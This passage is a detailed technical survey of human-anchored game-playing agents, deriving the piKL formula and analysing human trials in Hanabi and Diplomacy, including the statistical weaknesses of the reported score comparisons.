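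The clone should also reflect how much people vary. A best response to an average player may be a poor partner for both beginners and experts, so Hu and colleagues trained their stronger human model to imitate several levels of skill. Sampling the clone's moves would preserve more of people's uncertainty than always using its most likely move, as the pet game shows. In Hanabi, however, a sampled clone could also switch between conventions during a game in a way that no individual player would.

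An anchor limits the agent instead of improving its partner. It penalizes moves that people would rarely make, which keeps the game closer to positions the records cover and gives the agent fewer chances to exploit undefined responses. When two moves have nearly the same value, the anchor favors the more human one. Hu and colleagues combined an anchor with their better human model.

An anchor cannot correct every misleading clone. In the pet game, it would push Alice towards showing the pet only if people in the records usually showed it. If they usually signaled, the anchor would push her towards signaling, even though they were understood only 60% of the time.

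## How does an anchor keep a strong agent close to human play?

A human clone predicts people's moves well, but it also copies their mistakes and makes new ones. A search program, by contrast, can choose a move that no person would consider, because it simulates the rest of the game from the current position to estimate each move's value and picks the move with the highest estimate. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combines the two in a method called piKL, which uses a human clone as the anchor and weighs each move's estimated value against its probability under the clone.

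### Deriving the formula

Let Q(a) be the estimated value of move a, anchor(a) its probability under the clone, and P(a) the probability that the agent will choose it. The agent maximizes its expected value minus a penalty for departing from the anchor:

Σ P(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P ‖ anchor), where KL(P ‖ anchor) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / anchor(a)].

To find the best P, define a candidate policy

P\*(a) = anchor(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

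where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the value gives Q(a) = λ [log P\*(a) − log anchor(a) + log Z]. If we substitute this into the objective, the anchor terms cancel and leave

λ log Z − λ KL(P ‖ P\*).

Z doesn't depend on P, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore P\* itself, or

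P(a) ∝ anchor(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

When λ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every move, so the agent copies the clone. When λ is close to zero, the most valuable move that the clone might play gets almost all the probability. A move with zero probability under the clone stays at zero, whatever its value.

In a cooperative game the agent has no opponent to keep guessing, so it can simply make its most probable move. Taking the logarithm of the formula and multiplying by λ shows that this is the move with the largest

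Q(a) + λ log anchor(a).

In this greedy form, λ sets how much more a move must be worth for the agent to prefer it to one that people choose more often. If people choose one move eight times as often as another, the rarer move must be worth λ log 8, or about 2.1λ, more. Since λ is on the same scale as the game's values, a λ of 2 has a very different effect in Hanabi, where scores go up to 25, than in chess, where a win is worth 1.

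### A worked example

In a made-up example, a player has three moves, A, B and C, worth 6, 5 and 1 points. People usually choose B, and the clone gives the moves probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

| λ | Move A (worth 6) | Move B (worth 5) | Move C (worth 1) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 10% | 80% | 10% | 4.70 |
| 2 | 17% | 82% | 1% | 5.11 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% | Under 0.01% | 5.48 |
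| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Almost zero | 6.00 |

At a λ of 2, the agent chooses B, people's favorite move, about as often as people do, but it has almost stopped choosing C, the bad one. All of the gain in value comes from playing C less often. The agent gives up B for A, the slightly better move, only at lower values of λ. The greedy form picks B until λ falls below about 0.48, then switches to A.

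The penalty also limits how far the agent can drift from the clone. The agent could always copy the clone and incur no penalty, so it drifts only if it gains at least as much in value as the penalty subtracts. If D is the difference between the best and worst possible values, the divergence can't exceed D/λ. Jacob and colleagues prove that a version of piKL for games with simultaneous moves approaches the same limit. The limit is loose. In the example, it is 2.5 when λ is 2, while the actual divergence is about 0.08.

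### Chess and Go

Monte Carlo tree search, the usual search method for chess and Go, already contains an anchor. It explores moves to which a neural network assigns high probability and requires stronger evidence to favor other moves. Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that the resulting policy approximates one optimized with a KL penalty. Raising a setting called c_puct, which corresponds to λ, keeps play closer to the network's policy.

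Jacob and colleagues kept this method and used human clones as the network. For chess they used Maia, a set of clones McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained on about 10 million online games for each rating band. For Go they trained a clone on about 73,000 professional games. The search simulated 50 lines of play per move. The chess results below are for players rated 1900 to 1999, and draws count as half a win.

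| c_puct | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: wins against the clone | Go: human moves predicted | Go: wins against the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Search makes the agent both stronger and better at predicting people down to a setting of 2. Below that, the agent keeps getting stronger but predicts people less well, and at 0.5 it predicts them worse than the clone alone.

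Search can make an agent both stronger and better at predicting human moves because good players also look ahead. The clone often predicts natural-looking moves that lose to a reply a person would notice after some thought, and search removes them. If this explanation is right, search should improve prediction most for people who plan more, and it does. The best setting improved prediction by 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500, and 1.1 for those around 1900. In the strongest group, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2.2 in the slowest games, though the last figure is imprecise.

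When the anchor is too weak, the agent starts to choose moves for advantages that people don't see or that exist only in the search's estimates. Its play can then differ greatly from human play, as it does in strong Go programs trained without human games. Three versions of one such program, KataGo, predicted only about 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

The improvement in prediction is small, and most of the accuracy comes from the clone. The win rates come from games without human players, and they depend on how the clone chooses its moves. It sampled moves according to their probabilities, so it sometimes played unlikely ones. When both sides played their most likely moves more often, the chess agent's win rate fell from 72.2% to 62.4% at a setting of 10 but hardly changed at a setting of 2.

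### Hanabi

In Hanabi, search also has to deal with hidden cards, so the clone serves as the anchor, the model of the partner and the source of the values. As in OBL, a belief model proposes possible hands, but here it learned from games the clone played with itself. The program then runs 10,000 simulations per turn, divided among the legal moves. Each simulation plays out the rest of the game with both players following the clone, and the average result for each move is its Q.

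The clone learned from 235,954 Board Game Arena games. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* reports how often each version predicted the human move in 4,000 other games and how well two copies played together under strict scoring.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Score when sampling moves | Score when choosing the likeliest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |
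| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 18.65 | 22.36 |
| 10 | 63.7% | 15.23 | 21.98 |
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |

At a λ of 10, the agent predicts people's moves as well as the clone does and scores 6.4 points more when both sample their moves. Prediction accuracy is clearly lower once λ drops to 2. Unlike in chess, search doesn't reliably improve prediction at any setting. The best result, 63.71% at a λ of 20, is within the margin of error of the clone's 63.63%.

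A strong anchor still helps so much in Hanabi because of the size of typical mistakes. Under strict scoring, a third failed play can lose the team 15 points or more. At a λ of 10, a 15-point disadvantage makes a move about 4.5 times less likely relative to the alternatives, while a one-point disadvantage makes it only about 10% less likely, so the agent avoids the biggest mistakes and otherwise plays much like the clone. At a λ of 0.5, a single point changes the odds by a factor of more than seven, so a small advantage, or a small error in the estimates, can outweigh a strong human habit.

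Much of the clone's weakness comes from sampling unlikely moves. When the clone and the anchored search both always make their most likely moves, the search at a λ of 10 scores only 2.3 points more. The gain is even smaller when only one player searches, which is closer to playing with a human partner. The average score is then 21.45, and the searching player's partner is the same clone that the search uses to predict its partner's moves.

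The anchor also makes a searching agent's assumption about its partner more accurate. The agent assumes that its partner follows the clone, which is false if the partner is searching too. Without an anchor, two searching agents average 19.98, less than the 22.78 for one searching agent paired with a clone. At a λ of 0.5, two searching agents do better, averaging 23.72 compared with 23.07 for the mixed pair. The anchor keeps both agents close enough to the clone to predict each other well. It might help a human partner in the same way, if that person expects the agent to play roughly as people do.

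### Using the anchor in training

Thousands of simulations per turn take a lot of computing, so researchers also build the anchor into training. Hu and colleagues did this in 2022 with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of a move from the reward it brings and the estimated value of the next move. If h is what the agent has seen, h′ what it will have seen by its next turn, r the reward and γ a discount on later rewards, the update is

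Q(h, a) ← r + γ Q(h′, a′),

where a′ is the move with the largest Q(h′, a) + λ log anchor(a | h′).

Ordinary Q-learning chooses a′, the agent's expected next move, by value alone. Here the penalty also affects that choice, but the update doesn't subtract it from the score, so Q still estimates points. The agent uses the same rule to choose moves during training and play. Hu and colleagues suggest that λ can be lower here than for modeling people, because the main aim is no longer to match human moves.

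They improved their human model over several rounds but always used the original clone as the anchor. Using each round's result as the next anchor would weaken the penalty. If the values stay the same, k rounds at a given λ produce the same policy as one round at λ/k. In the made-up example, four rounds at a λ of 2 would produce the policy in the row for 0.5, where the agent chooses A almost half the time.

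Policy-gradient training adjusts a network's move probabilities directly, so the penalty can go straight into the quantity that training minimizes:

(1 − λ) × ordinary training loss + λ KL(anchor ‖ P).

Dizdarević and colleagues used this formula to turn their Hanabi clones into proxies. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used it for simulated drivers in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, and a later section covers their results. In this formula, λ is a share between 0 and 1, so its values aren't comparable with those in piKL.

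### Reversing the divergence

piKL uses KL(P ‖ anchor), which averages over the moves of the agent's policy, P. The policy-gradient formula also reverses the direction, using KL(anchor ‖ P), which averages over the anchor's moves. Monte Carlo tree search implicitly uses this reverse direction too.

The piKL direction heavily penalizes moves that people almost never make. Suppose an agent makes some strange move 20% of the time and otherwise chooses among the remaining moves in the same proportions as the clone. If the clone gives the strange move a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is 0.88 in the piKL direction and 0.22 in reverse. If the clone gives it one in a million, the divergence rises to 2.26 in the piKL direction but stays at 0.22 in reverse. The piKL direction should therefore protect better than the reverse against an agent that exploits a clone's arbitrary responses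 to strange moves.

The reverse direction heavily penalizes an agent for dropping moves that people make. In the earlier example, an agent that always played B would have a divergence of 0.22 in the piKL direction but an infinite one in reverse, because it never plays A or C. Minimizing the reverse divergence is equivalent to training the agent to predict moves sampled from the clone, so the penalty works like continued behavioral cloning.

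This preserves bad habits as well as good ones. With the reverse penalty, the best policy is

P(a) = λ anchor(a) / (c − Q(a)),

where c is a number above the highest value, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a bad move now falls much more slowly than with piKL's exponential. In the example, move C keeps a probability of about 3% at a λ of 2 and 1% at 0.5, compared with 1% and under 0.01% for piKL.

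Jacob and colleagues write that the exact form of the penalty wasn't critical in their work. But they used the piKL direction in Hanabi and the reverse direction in chess and Go, so their results don't include a comparison of the two within one game.

### Anchoring and grounding

An anchor limits which moves an agent chooses, whereas grounding limits what it infers from its partner's moves. In the earlier example, Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is green, and a grounded Bob waits. An anchored Bob's belief model assumes that Alice hints as people do. If people usually give this hint for playable cards, he expects the card to be playable, and the clone would probably play it too.

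The difference reverses when Alice chooses the hint. A grounded Alice may give a hint that no person would give, as long as its literal content is useful, but an anchored Alice will rarely do so.

In the piKL formula, the interpretation of past moves affects only Q, and the anchor is a separate factor. OBL's rule, which makes each move's probability proportional to exp(Q/T), is the same formula with an anchor that gives every legal move equal probability. A designer could therefore keep OBL's grounded values and replace that uniform anchor with a human one.

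The combination would probably help Alice more than Bob. If two hints were about equally useful in literal terms, she would choose the more human one. Bob's grounded estimate would be that the green card will probably fail, but the anchor would push him toward playing it. He would play it anyway if λ were high and ignore the convention if λ were low. Neither Jacob and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested this combination, since both groups interpreted past moves with models of human play.

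### What an anchor cannot supply

An anchor can't give an agent any knowledge of human play that the clone lacks. In positions unlike any in the game records, the penalty pulls the agent towards the clone's unreliable predictions. The anchored agent of Dizdarević and colleagues, whose clone was trained on only the 1,858 released games, scored far below OBL when paired with their human proxies.

The same applies to conventions that are missing from the records. If the clone almost never hints at one card to get another played, the anchor makes that hint unlikely. Search that uses the clone as the partner usually won't make up for this, for the same reason that a best response to the clone wouldn't learn the hint. The problem would barely affect overall prediction accuracy, since such plays are a small share of human moves.

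An anchor also can't fit one particular partner. Jacob and colleagues note that their Hanabi clone represents the average behavior of everyone in its data, and that a real player may make moves the clone never would. An exact calculation of the hidden cards could then rule out every possible hand, so they used a learned belief model instead. A clone that takes the history of the game into account may pick up some of a partner's habits, and separate clones for each rating band, as in chess, describe a narrower group. Changing λ doesn't solve the problem. If most people in the records use color hints to say "play this" and Bob uses rank hints, raising λ brings Alice closer to the majority, while lowering it moves her away from the majority but not necessarily closer to Bob.

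## How did human-anchored agents do with real Hanabi players?

In 2022, Hu and colleagues tested piKL3, an agent anchored to human games, with real Hanabi players. Strangers averaged more points with piKL3 than with human experts, and experts averaged more with piKL3 than with BR-BC. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and neither experiment included an agent built without human data.

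### How piKL3 works

piKL3 starts from the clone of Board Game Arena players that averages 19.72 points with itself. The roughly 240,000 games behind it cover everything played on the site in a certain period, good or bad. The researchers built on the clone in three steps, each with its own anchor and λ.

| Step | Anchor | λ | Problem it is meant to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model players of several strengths | The human clone | Around 1, 2, 5 or 10 | The clone plays worse than strong people |
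| Train a best response to those players | The human clone | 0.1 | The agent exploits quirks in its partner |
| Search during play | The best response | 2 | The agent makes severe errors in unfamiliar positions |

To model stronger players, the researchers generated 250,000 games in which both players chose their moves by piKL search. The program drew each player's λ separately, so a player that closely imitated people could be paired with one that relied more on search. Each turn used 10,000 simulations, and a game took about five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). Generating all the games took 42 hours on 500 GPUs.

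A new network then learned to imitate these games. It receives the approximate λ as an input, so it can play at four strengths. Even at its weakest, it averages 21.81 points when playing with itself, far above the 15.88 that people averaged in the records, so it represents good to excellent players, not beginners.

Next, the researchers trained an agent as a best response to this network, whose strength varied from game to game. With a λ of 0.1, the anchor mainly decides between moves of nearly equal value. If people choose one move a hundred times as often as another, the rarer move needs an advantage of only 0.46 points to offset this. At a million times as often, it needs 1.4 points, which still discourages very strange moves. Repeating the first step many times at a low λ should lead to the same policy, so someone with enough computing power could skip the best-response step.

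The best response is a network, so it can play arbitrarily badly in positions unlike any it trained on. To address this, piKL3 also searches during the game, with 5,000 simulations per turn. The search models the partner on the players in the 250,000 generated games, without estimating the partner's strength. It is anchored to the best response instead of the human clone. At a λ of 2, a move with a hundredth of the probability that the best response gives its first choice must be worth 9.2 points more to replace that choice. Search will therefore rarely change the network's move for a small gain, but it can when that move would lose the team's last life.

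Search can also go wrong in unfamiliar positions, because it relies on a belief model to guess the hidden cards. That model learned from games between two networks, so a person's odd moves could mislead it. Hu and colleagues still expect search to help, because a few simulated turns often expose a disastrous move. They don't report the complete agent's scores with simulated partners, so there is no direct measure of what search adds.

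The BR-BC agent in the experiments trained with the original clone and without an anchor, and it did not search during play. It therefore differs from piKL3 in all three steps, though both learned from the same human games.

### One game with a stranger

For the first experiment, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 players ("testers") through Reddit, the Board Game Arena forum, Twitter, Facebook advertisements and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. They also recruited human experts, each with more than 500 hours of play, from a well-known Discord group. Each tester played with an expert, with BR-BC and with piKL3, in random order.

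The games took place on a modified copy of the hanab.live site that gave everyone a random username, had no chat, and did not let players choose their partners. The agents paused before each move, for longer when several moves looked about equally good, so that their speed would not reveal that they were agents. Testers received a gift card of $40 or $80 for finishing their games, and the researchers paid the experts for their time, so nobody earned more by scoring higher.

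The table shows average scores under the strict rule, with standard errors. Testers rated their own skill.

| Testers | With human experts | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
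| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts with a varied group of players. Its lead is 2.64 points. If we treat the two sets of games as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.47² + 1.28²) ≈ 1.95,

so the lead is about 1.35 standard errors. If the two kinds of partner were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 18% of the time.

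This calculation may be too pessimistic, because the same testers played with both partners. A paired comparison is more precise when people who do well with one partner also tend to do well with the other. The correlation between a tester's two scores would have to be about 0.53 for piKL3's lead to reach the usual 5% threshold. Differences between the four skill groups account for a correlation of only about 0.12, so most of the required correlation would have to come from differences within the groups. Checking this would require the individual scores, but Hu and colleagues report only averages.

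Under strict scoring, a team that loses its last life scores zero, so a single game is a very noisy measure. The paper doesn't report how many games ended in zero, but its averages and standard errors are consistent with about 20 zeros in the 56 games with experts and about 13 with each agent. The other games would have averaged around 22 points with every kind of partner. On this estimate, piKL3's entire lead over the experts comes from having about seven fewer games end in zero.

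A trial would need roughly 240 games with each kind of partner to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, or fewer if the paired scores were strongly correlated. Hu and colleagues write that they struggled to find enough people who would play in good faith and that arranging anonymous games between people took a lot of work.

### Why experts did badly with strangers

Expert testers did very well with human expert partners, averaging 23.14 points. That was 6.21 points more than they averaged with BR-BC, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors, and 3.85 more than with piKL3, a gap of about 1.7 standard errors. The gap with BR-BC is clearer than any of the differences in the overall averages.

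The other 42 testers averaged 11.7 points with human experts, 16.7 with BR-BC and 16.5 with piKL3. The agents' advantage in this group is between 2.2 and 2.4 standard errors. Four skill groups and three kinds of partner allow many comparisons, so one or two might show a difference this large by chance. Even so, the evidence that the agents are better partners than experts is stronger for non-experts than for all testers combined.

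Hu and colleagues suggest that experts play well together because their community has settled on a few sets of conventions, which its members recognize quickly. An expert who expects a partner to know these conventions may give hints that a beginner misreads, and may also read too much into the beginner's replies. The researchers add that the basic two-player game isn't very popular among advanced players, who mostly play with people they know and discuss strategy afterwards.

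The agents may also have had an advantage because their training games came from Board Game Arena, where advanced players are less common. They had learned how ordinary players give and follow hints, while the experts came from a community with its own conventions. The agents' higher scores with non-experts don't mean they are stronger Hanabi players.

The conditions also took away some of the ways people normally adjust to a stranger. An expert could not ask whether the tester was a beginner or agree on what a color hint meant. Each pairing lasted a single game, so the expert had little time to work out either from the tester's moves. These rules made the comparison fair, because the agents couldn't chat either. But an expert who could talk briefly with a beginner before the game might do much better than 9.12 points.

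### BR-BC with people

BR-BC averaged about 6.5 points less with the testers than with its clone, and piKL3's scores dropped nearly as much. piKL3's best response had averaged about 23 points with the players it trained with, and the complete agent averaged 17.18 with people. Exploiting the clone's errors could explain BR-BC's drop, but piKL3 had an anchor to prevent exploitation, so something else probably caused most of the drop for both agents.

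The testers' skill is a likely cause, because neither agent had trained with partners who make mistakes as often as beginners do. The original clone played more consistently than people do, and the stronger models for piKL3 played better still. This would also explain why piKL3's extra steps didn't visibly help with beginners and intermediate players, who scored slightly more with BR-BC.

piKL3 did better with expert testers, by 2.36 points, but this is less than one standard error. The averages fit three lost games out of 14 with BR-BC and two with piKL3, so most of the difference could come from a single game.

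The scores therefore don't suggest that any strange moves by BR-BC did much harm in a first game. They also can't show whether people found BR-BC confusing. Hu and colleagues report no questionnaire about trust or teamwork, and they don't say whether testers could tell which partners were human.

### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3's advantages to be clearer with experts, because it had trained with stronger players and could use search to help it in unfamiliar positions. In the second experiment, each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between piKL3 and BR-BC, with the first agent chosen at random. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 for every point. A few games ended early for technical reasons and did not count.

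| | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% | 31.9% |

The paper gives p-values of 0.097 for the difference in average score and 0.058 for the difference in perfect games. These match one-sided tests, which are used to check only whether piKL3 is better. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that direction, but even with one, neither result reaches the 5% threshold. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.12.

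The p-values also match a calculation that treats every game as independent, although each expert played many games. Each person played at most 20, so at least 12 experts took part, but the paper doesn't give the number. Because experts alternated between the two agents, the comparison would be more precise than the p-values imply if experts differed only in general skill, but less precise if some played better with piKL3 and others with BR-BC. Comparing the two agents within each expert's games would account for both possibilities.

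Hu and colleagues argue that a one-point gain matters more than it seems, because improvement gets harder near the maximum of 25. In their training runs, going from 20 points to 21 took about as long as reaching 20 from scratch. That is a reason to value the gain if it is real, but it doesn't make the gain any less likely to be due to chance.

Experts here averaged 4.3 points more with BR-BC and 2.9 more with piKL3 than expert testers had in a single game. These experts had time to learn each agent's habits, and they knew from the start that their partner was an AI, so they had less reason to expect it to follow their community's conventions. They also had money at stake. But the earlier averages come from only 14 testers, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

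If practice did help, it may have helped BR-BC more, since an expert can learn to avoid situations that an agent handles badly. Scores for each successive game would show whether it did, and whether piKL3 had a larger lead in the first game, but the paper reports only the overall averages.

Search during play was meant to prevent disasters, but these were rare even without it. The averages and standard errors are consistent with about eight lost games with BR-BC and six with piKL3. More of the difference in average score seems to come from games the team finished, which averaged roughly half a point more with piKL3. A best response trained with stronger partners might produce that gain without search.

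The trial can't separate these explanations, because Hu and colleagues tested only the complete agent. A version without search would have shown whether 5,000 simulations per turn are worthwhile, and a version trained with the original clone would have shown whether modeling stronger players matters. The researchers say they left these versions out because of their budget and the difficulty of running experiments with people.

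### Why there was no OBL group

Both agents in these experiments learned from human games, so the results can't show how much that data helped. Hu and colleagues considered including agents trained without human data but decided the comparison would be unfair. They note that such agents score about 16 points with a slightly stronger clone, while piKL3 and BR-BC score around 23.

That gap poorly predicts how the agents would compare when playing with real people, because piKL3 and BR-BC had trained with the partners used to measure it and OBL had not. With the testers, both agents scored about six points below 23.

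Comparing agents that had different information is also reasonable, though it would be unfair if the aim were to rank learning algorithms given the same resources. A designer deciding whether to collect human games wants to know how much they would improve the agent. If OBL had scored far lower with the testers, that would have been strong evidence that the data was valuable.

OBL scored well with the proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues in 2025, which suggests that it could have been a serious competitor in 2022, so its omission matters more.

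The limited budget is a better reason for leaving out OBL. Adding it as a partner for every tester would have required 56 more games and longer sessions, and the study could still have detected only a large difference. If OBL's standard error had been similar to those of the other agents, its score would have had to differ from piKL3's by about 3.5 points to reach the 5% significance threshold, unless pairing scores by tester had greatly reduced the error.

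The closest evidence from people is the 2025 trial by Siu and colleagues. According to an appendix, people also scored more points with the OBL agents than with Other-Play or Any-Play. We can't use this trial to rank the OBL agents against piKL3, because it used partial scoring and different participants. Many of the 241 participants had never played Hanabi, and 93 rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or higher on a numerical scale.

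### Trials since 2022

No one appears to have repeated either experiment or had real people play with another agent anchored to human Hanabi games. The earlier human-AI studies that Fukushima and colleagues reviewed in September 2026 include no such trial, and neither agent in Attig and colleagues' 2026 study was anchored to human games.

The closest later test is a small one in Hu and Sadigh's *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023). They used the same anchored form of Q-learning as piKL3's second step, but with a language model as the anchor instead of a clone of human play. They gave the model a written instruction, such as to play cards after a color hint, and used it to identify which kinds of move fitted. The agents started as OBL level 1 and trained further with copies of themselves.

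Ten people each played three games in random order, one with each of three agents. One agent had no anchor. Another had an anchor, but the person did not see its instruction. The third followed a different instruction, which the person read before playing.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Anchored, instruction hidden | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
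| Anchored, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

The anchor alone did not help, but knowing the instruction added about 11 points, or roughly 2.8 standard errors. Even with only ten people, this effect is much clearer than any difference between piKL3 and BR-BC. It also fits the 2022 results, in which human experts did well with partners who shared their conventions and badly with most others. An anchor can lead an agent to a sensible convention, but a person who doesn't know which convention it uses may still misread its hints.

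The agent without an anchor was no longer grounded, because further training in self-play led it to signal playable cards with a mixture of color and rank hints. Its 9.80 points therefore don't measure how well OBL plays with people.

The piKL3 experiments are hard to repeat, partly because the agent was not released. Siu and colleagues report that its developers attributed this to difficulties with the game records they had bought. A new team would need its own game records and a great deal of computing time before it could start recruiting players.

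The games released for the 2025 challenge are only a partial substitute. There are 1,858 two-player games, less than 1% of what piKL3 used, and they come from a much stronger group of players. The average score is 23.37 points and the lowest is 13, so none of the games ended on a third failed play. An agent anchored to these games would learn how experienced players cooperate when things go well, but almost nothing about how beginners play.

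The proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues are themselves anchored agents. The researchers have proposed live tests of these proxies, and adding OBL, whose weights are public, would provide the comparison that the 2022 experiments left out.

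## Is human data needed in Diplomacy and driving?

Hanabi players share one goal, but Diplomacy players need partners who are also their rivals, and drivers have to coordinate with strangers who have different destinations. People have played Diplomacy against agents trained with human data and agents trained without it, a comparison that was missing from the Hanabi trials of piKL3. In both Diplomacy and driving, the main agents trained without human data use self-play rather than off-belief learning. The uniqueness proof for off-belief learning requires players to take turns, whereas Diplomacy players and drivers all move at the same time.

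### Why Diplomacy has many stable ways of playing

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring location, support another unit or help carry one across water. Attacks usually need support, which can come from another player's unit, so players form temporary alliances even though only one of them can win. In the no-press version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their orders. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of the number of centers they hold, divided by the sum of the squares for all players. Seven equally good players would each average 1/7, or about 14.3%.

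Suppose two allies can capture a location if one attacks and the other supports the attack. The support has to match the attack exactly, so the plan fails if both attack or both support. Either division of roles is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own orders. An agent that always attacks in this position will fail with a partner who does the same, just as agents with opposite light codes fail in the pet game. Larger choices, such as which neighbor to ally with, can also have several equilibria.

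In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it doesn't matter which equilibrium strategy an agent learns. Each one guarantees at least the same expected score whatever the opponent does, so the agent can learn one through self-play without knowing how people play. This guarantee doesn't hold in Diplomacy, which has seven players.

### An agent trained from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA for both situations without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA uses one network to propose plausible combinations and another to estimate the score from each resulting position. On every turn, it searches for an approximate equilibrium among the proposals. It also alters the orders of neighboring units to find better combinations. Both networks then learn from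 the result.

In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practice against it first. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, usually the weaker side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after an adjustment that reduces the effect of luck.

In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot learned from human games and searches one turn ahead. The "human-start agent" trained in nearly the same way as DORA, but its networks had first learned from human games, and it took its candidate orders from the human-trained network throughout training.

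| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-start agent | 0.5% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below 14.3% when alone among six copies of the other. If DORA were simply weaker, the lone SearchBot should have done well. The same happened with the two runs of DORA, which differed only in their random seed. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria, and that neither matches the way people play. This resembles the failure of self-play Hanabi agents in cross-play, although here the lone agent also faces six players who coordinate well among themselves.

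The agent that started from human games did far better among SearchBots, so reinforcement learning can make an agent much stronger while keeping it compatible with human-like players. The human games seem to have determined which equilibrium it approached. But SearchBot is only a proxy for people, and not very hard to beat, so it was still unclear how DORA would do with people.

### Several lambdas for the opponents, a small one for the agent

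*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) answered that question with a tournament and introduced a new agent, Diplodocus. Diplodocus builds on piKL-hedge, the form of piKL that *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduced for simultaneous moves. In Hanabi, piKL can estimate each move's value by assuming that the partner follows the clone, but in Diplomacy a move's value depends on the choices of six other players, who are also reasoning about everyone else.

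The algorithm therefore simulates many rounds of choices for a single turn. In each round, every player picks an action, meaning a full set of orders, from their current policy. The program then updates Q(a), the average score that action a would have earned against the others' choices so far, and calculates a new policy for each player:

P(a) ∝ exp{ [Q(a) + λ log anchor(a)] / (κ + λ) }.

The temperature κ shrinks with each round. As it approaches zero, the formula becomes the usual piKL rule. The method is a form of regret minimization with a human anchor added. Regret minimization shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds.

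Diplodocus draws a new λ for each player in every round, with equal chances of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, whereas using a single λ would model all players as equally close to the human clone. A game's score lies between 0 and 1, so when λ is 0.1, an action that people choose one-hundredth as often as another must be worth 46 percentage points more to make up for it. When λ is 0.0001, it needs to be worth only 0.05 percentage points more. The mixture represents a population in which some players keep close to human habits and others pursue small advantages.

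After the simulated rounds, Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. It therefore models other players as behaving like people and treating it as a typical member of the population, but it is almost free to choose the best response. On the first turn, it uses higher λ values for all players, including 0.01 for itself, so that its openings are varied and look more human.

This approach, unlike a best response to a clone, accounts for people being less likely than the clone to make very bad moves. The agent also faces several kinds of opponent, so it has less opportunity to adapt to the quirks of one network.

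### The tournament with people

Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent, and the players knew an agent was present but not which player it was. The researchers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion. Four agents, including two versions of Diplodocus trained with different mixtures of λ, played 50 games each. The ranks below cover the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games. They are based on a rating that corrects for opponents' strength and starting positions.

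| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor in training and play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor in training and play | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
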